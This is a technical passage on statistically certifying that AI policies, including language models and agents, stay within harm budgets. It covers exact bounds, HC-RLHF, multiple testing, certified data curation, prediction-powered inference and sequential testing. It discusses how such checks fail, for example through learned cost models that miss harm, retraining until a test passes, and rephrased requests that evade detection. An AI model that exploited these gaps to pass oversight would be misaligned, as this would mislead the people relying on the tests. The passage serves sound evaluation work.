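where g is positive if the policy is unsafe. The usual design splits the data in two, trains a candidate on one part, and computes an upper bound on g from the other. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The test works on any frozen policy, including one the firm buys from a supplier, but it can only accept or refuse. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out, a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a policy that another algorithm has trained.

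### How many labels a test needs

Suppose reviewers label n independent tasks and find no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 labels the bound is 0.99%. If reviewers find k violations instead of none, the bound is the violation rate at which the probability of finding k or fewer is 5%. This is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) describes the exact interval as conservative, but the interval keeps its stated confidence however rare the event is.

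Other methods do worse on rare events. When a sample of 300 tasks contains no harm, Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose upper bound of 7.1% on the harm rate. A normal approximation gives a bound of zero, because the sample contains no variation. That bound is wrong too often, since a policy that does harm in 0.5% of tasks has a 22% chance of doing none in a sample of 300.

The table shows how many labels it takes to establish, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below a limit.

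| Limit on the true rate | No violations found | 1 violation found | 3 violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 7,750 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 77,500 |

With the smallest samples, only policies much safer than the limit are likely to pass. With 299 labels and a 1% limit, a single violation fails the policy, so a policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% fails more than three-quarters of the time. With 300 labels and a 5% limit, a policy passes with up to eight violations. A policy with a true rate of 1% almost always passes, but one with a true rate of 4% passes only 15% of the time.

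The 95% confidence means an unsafe policy passes at most 5% of the time, but the share of passing policies that are safe can be well below 95%. If a firm tests 100 policies that are just over budget and one that is safe, about five unsafe policies will pass and at most one safe policy will.

### What HC-RLHF certifies

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian design to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, fits a reward model and a cost model to human comparisons, then trains the language model to maximise reward subject to

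mean(ĉ) + K × sd(ĉ) ≤ τ.

Here mean(ĉ) and sd(ĉ) are the mean and standard deviation of the learned cost over sampled answers, τ is the limit, and K depends on the confidence level and the sample sizes. The added term makes training aim below the limit, so that the candidate is more likely to pass the test that follows. In the test, the candidate answers m fresh prompts and the algorithm computes

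U = mean(ĉ) + t × sd(ĉ)/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution. It returns the candidate only if U is within the limit. With 4,000 answers, a mean of −0.2, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.10 and U is −0.10, which passes a limit of 0. The published pseudocode compares U with 0 whatever the value of τ, which is too lenient when τ is negative, but subtracting τ from each score corrects this.

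The theorem guarantees that the algorithm returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ. An unsafe model can pass the test only if its true mean is above U, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, though Chittepu and colleagues note that Hoeffding's inequality can replace this assumption if costs are bounded. The guarantee also requires deployment prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

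"Unsafe" has a narrow meaning in this theorem, because Chittepu and colleagues define g as

g = E[ĉ] − τ.

The theorem therefore bounds the mean of the learned cost. By the transfer identity, the mean true cost can exceed τ by as much as E[c\* − ĉ], and the test does not measure this difference. Training and the test use the same cost model, so if training has moved the policy towards harm that ĉ misses, the test misses it too. The limit is also hard to interpret because HC-RLHF fits the cost to comparisons alone, without the absolute safety labels of Safe RLHF, so the zero point of the cost is arbitrary.

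The theorem would cover true harm if the last step used trusted labels. The firm could still train on ĉ, but it would define g as the probability of a harmful answer minus the budget and have reviewers label the candidate's answers. With 4,000 labels, a budget of 1% and δ = 0.1, the exact test would pass a candidate with at most 31 harmful answers.

In the first of two experiments on the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters 30 times on resampled data, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. No run produced a model over the limit. If the runs were independent, the failure rate would be below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the guaranteed maximum of 10%. But every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches unsafe candidates.

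The second experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model and five limits, with one run for each. Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF both met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's stricter constraint during training could explain this difference even if the test had no effect. In both experiments, the learned cost also determined which models counted as safe. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times. This suggests some real improvement, but a relative judgement doesn't establish an upper limit on the rate of harm.

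*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses "certifiable" for a guarantee that involves no test. It replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty λ on any excess over the budget. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a violation can gain at most R, so the best penalised policy exceeds the budget by at most R/λ. This bound applies to the learned cost and assumes that training finds the best policy. The cost model agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time, so its disagreement rate of about 8% is larger than a 5% budget.

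### Choosing among several candidates

A firm often wants to test several versions of a system and deploy the most useful one that passes. Testing each at 95% confidence isn't enough, because every extra test adds another chance of a false pass. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a multiple-testing problem. The method computes a p-value for each version, which measures how surprising the test data would be if the true risk exceeded the limit α. For yes-or-no labels, the p-value can be the probability of seeing k or fewer violations in n tasks when the true rate is α, where k is the number observed. If 300 tasks produce no violations and the limit is 1%, the p-value is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

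The simplest correction divides the permitted error δ by the number of settings. If the office agent's filter has 20 possible thresholds, each threshold must pass at a level of 0.25% instead of 5%, which takes about 600 clean labels instead of 300. The same labelled drafts can serve all 20 tests, because the threshold only determines which drafts the filter lets through.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 5% among the thresholds. Before looking at the labels, the firm orders the thresholds, perhaps from strictest to most permissive. It then tests each in turn at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence does, which happens at most 5% of the time. The firm can use the same data to choose among the thresholds that passed. If none passed, it doesn't deploy.

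### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use fixed-sequence testing on recorded behaviour before any policy exists. Their method starts from a dataset of whole episodes, some of which exceed the cost budget. It works as follows:

1. Comparisons of short clips, which say only which clip is safer, train a model that scores every episode.
2. A labeller says whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes exceeded the budget.
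3. The algorithm tests selections of the best-scoring episodes, starting with the top 15% and moving towards the top 70%. It keeps the largest selection it reaches before a test fails.
4. A policy learns to imitate the episodes in that selection.

With α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the algorithm has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the episodes are unsafe. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the top 15%, and the first test of the 25% limit passes if at most four of those 30 (about 13%) are unsafe.

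The resulting policies had average costs within budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but the algorithm issued a certificate on only four. On the others, it selected a policy cautiously and reported that it had no certificate.

The certificate applies only to the training set, so a policy trained on that set can still exceed the cost budget. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, which met the 25% standard, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even imitating only episodes that were truly within budget produced policies over budget on three of 20 tasks. Small copying errors can lead a policy into situations that the recorded episodes never reached. Conversely, a policy trained on many unsafe episodes may be within budget or only slightly over it if those episodes barely exceeded the budget, such as episodes with a cost of 26 against a budget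 of 25.

Haroon and Fleming also measured how often issued certificates are false by repeating the random choice of 200 labels thousands of times. On the PointGoal1 task, 65% of draws produced a certificate, and 7% of those certificates were false. On the Ant task, only 25 of 6,000 draws produced a certificate, and all 25 were false. The theorem holds in both cases because it limits the probability of issuing a false certificate to δ across all draws, including those that produce no certificate. The share of certificates that are false can be as high as δ divided by the probability of getting a certificate.

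Errors in the comparisons did much less damage than errors in the 200 labels could. When Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30% of the comparisons, the scores became worse at picking out safe episodes, but the rate of false certificates never exceeded 10% because the labels that tested the selection were still correct. If the labeller had overlooked one in five unsafe episodes, a certified limit of 25% unsafe episodes would have allowed a true share of 31%. The experiments didn't test the effect of labelling errors, since all the labels came from the simulator's own cost function.

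They then tested the frozen policies directly. When an episode's total cost can range from 0 to 1,000, their confidence bound adds a term of about 71 with 100 episodes but only 3.5 with 2,000, so 100 episodes can't show that a policy meets a budget of 20 or 25. With 2,000 fresh episodes for each policy, the bound was within budget for all five training runs on ten of the 15 tasks. On PointCircle1, which had a budget of 25, three runs had average costs between about 5 and 7, and the other two had average costs of 28 and 59. The firm therefore has to test the policy it will deploy, not another one from the same training procedure.

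### Combining model scores with trusted labels

Trusted labels are expensive, while a classifier can score millions of tasks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two without assuming that the classifier is accurate. For a rate of harm, the estimate is

(average of ĉ over many tasks) + (average of c\* − ĉ over the audited tasks).

The second term estimates the classifier's bias on the policy's own tasks and corrects for it.

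Suppose the classifier flags 0.8% of a million tasks. Reviewers audit 2,000 randomly chosen tasks and find ten harmful ones that the classifier missed, but no false alarms. The correction is 10/2,000 = 0.5 percentage points, so the estimated true rate is 1.3%. Its standard error is

√(0.005 × 0.995 / 2,000) ≈ 0.16 points,

because the sampling error of the million scores is negligible. The upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.3 + 1.645 × 0.16, or about 1.56%. This uses a normal approximation. The exact bound on the rate of missed violations is 0.85%, and adding it to the flagged 0.8% gives 1.65%. False alarms could only make the true rate lower, so ignoring them is safe.

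The audit alone would be less precise. If it contained 26 harmful tasks, or 1.3%, the normal upper bound would be 1.72%, and it would need about 5,200 labels instead of 2,000 to match the precision of the combined estimate. The gain depends on the classifier. If the classifier flagged nothing, the combined estimate would equal the audit's. If it raised many random false alarms, the correction could be noisier than the audit alone, unless the firm gave the scores less weight.

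*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the inference. If the firm trains its classifier on the audit labels, the classifier will make fewer errors on the audited tasks than on other tasks, and the correction will be too small. The audited tasks must also be a random sample of the tasks whose rate the firm wants to estimate.

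The normal approximation is unreliable when misses are rare. If the classifier misses harm in 0.1% of tasks, an audit of 2,000 tasks has a 13.5% chance of finding no misses. The estimated correction and its standard error are then both zero, and the bound is too low. This case alone is more frequent than the 5% failure rate the bound is supposed to have. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that, on one dataset of rare events, its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

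Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the audit differently. They estimate the classifier's false-alarm rate a and miss rate m, convert the budget d into a limit on flagged tasks as in the earlier correction for known error rates, and subtract a margin for uncertainty. The limit is

q₀ − 1.645 √( q₀(1 − q₀)/N + d² m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − d)² a(1 − a)/n₀ ),

where q₀ = a + (1 − a − m)d, N is the number of tasks that the classifier scores, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless tasks in the audit. With the earlier values of d = 5%, a = 2% and m = 10%, q₀ is 6.4%. If the classifier scores 100,000 tasks and the audit contains 100 harmful and 1,900 harmless ones, the limit falls to 5.8%, which corresponds to a true rate of 4.3%. A normal test on the 2,000 trusted labels alone would pass a policy with a measured rate of 4.2%, so the classifier hardly helps here.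 Most of the margin comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments and on answers to harmful prompts, prediction-powered tests usually passed more of the safe models than their own method did. The advantage of their method is that it shows which kind of error limits the test. They describe its guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem controls the rate of false passes only up to terms that shrink like 1/√n₁, where n₁ is the number of harmful examples, and similar quantities. With ten harmful examples, 1/√n₁ is 0.32, so the theorem gives little assurance of a 5% error rate. They acknowledge that the approximation can be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact bounds as an improvement.

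### Repeated tests

A test loses its guarantee if the firm keeps retraining until a policy passes. If the firm tests 20 unsafe policies on separate fresh samples, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing one test set can be worse, because the developers learn from each failure what the set contains.

Tangri and Calliess (2026) solve this in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* by dividing a fixed error allowance among all future tests. In the simplest version, test j gets a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), and the shares never add up to more than 1. With a total allowance of 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth gets 0.045%. Showing that a rate is below 1% then takes about 370 clean labels in the first test, 770 in the tenth and 1,220 in the hundredth, so the number of labels needed per test grows slowly. Their full method, Dejavu,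 also passes the allowance of a successful test on to later ones.

Dejavu also lets the firm check the result as labels arrive and stop as soon as the policy passes. An ordinary confidence bound covers only one check, so the method works like a bet that the policy is within budget. Suppose the budget is 5% and the starting stake is 1. With a moderate bet, each harmless task multiplies the stake by 1.025 and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.525. If the policy is over budget, the stake shrinks on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The policy passes when the stake reaches 20, which takes 122 harmless tasks in a row. Each harmful task requires about 26 more harmless ones. The largest possible bet needs only 59 harmless tasks, the same as the exact test, but one harmful task reduces the stake to zero.

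An unsafe candidate may do harm during its own test. Reviewers can check an office agent's actions before they take effect, but a robot has to move to be tested. Dejavu therefore evaluates a candidate on episodes from the current safe policy. It multiplies the cost at each step by the candidate's probability of taking the actions so far, divided by the current policy's probability of taking them, which is another change of measure. These factors can become very large, reaching 117 if the candidate is 1.1 times as likely to take each of 50 actions. The theorem assumes a known upper limit on the factors, and cutting off larger ones would underestimate the candidate's cost. The firm can check for this because the average factor should be 1, and cutting off large factors lowers it.

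On three simulated tasks, Tangri and Calliess found that Dejavu kept its guarantee over the whole sequence of deployments and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. CPO earned the most reward but often deployed policies whose costs exceeded the limit. The simulator supplied the true costs.

### Changed conditions and wrong labels

A test result applies to one frozen system under the test conditions. The system includes any filter and the number of answers sampled, because stronger selection can increase missed violations. A rise in the share of risky requests can put an unchanged policy over budget, as with Latham and Moharrami's bound. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may also rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

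*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five language models on harmful requests in five forms, including English, Chinese and a mixture of languages. It concluded that testing only one standard wording of each request can give a misleading picture of how a model responds to other wordings.

The same experiments show how much the choice of labels can affect a test. A detector that searched for fixed phrases labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A language model judge agreed closely with a human annotator on 185 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The language model is a much better judge than the phrase detector, but comparing it with one annotator can't reveal errors that they share.

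Very rare harms require an impractical number of labels. Showing that harm occurs in less than one task in a million takes about three million clean labels. Adding classifier scores doesn't remove this requirement, because the rate of violations that the classifier misses still has to be estimated from trusted labels. If an audit of 2,000 tasks finds no missed violations, their rate may still be as high as 0.15%. At that rate, a firm with a million tasks a year would have 1,500 harmful ones that the classifier doesn't flag.

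False alarms in the trusted labels are easier to correct than missed harm. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of harmless tasks, even a perfectly safe policy has only a 5% chance of a clean sample of 300, but a second review of the few flagged tasks can remove the false alarms. Missed harm could be in any task that reviewers marked harmless. If they miss at most 20% of this policy's harmful tasks, a clean sample of 300 still gives an upper bound on the harm rate, though it rises from 0.99% to 1.24%. But if all the reviewers overlook harmful calendar invitations, no number of clean labels can bound how often the agent sends them.
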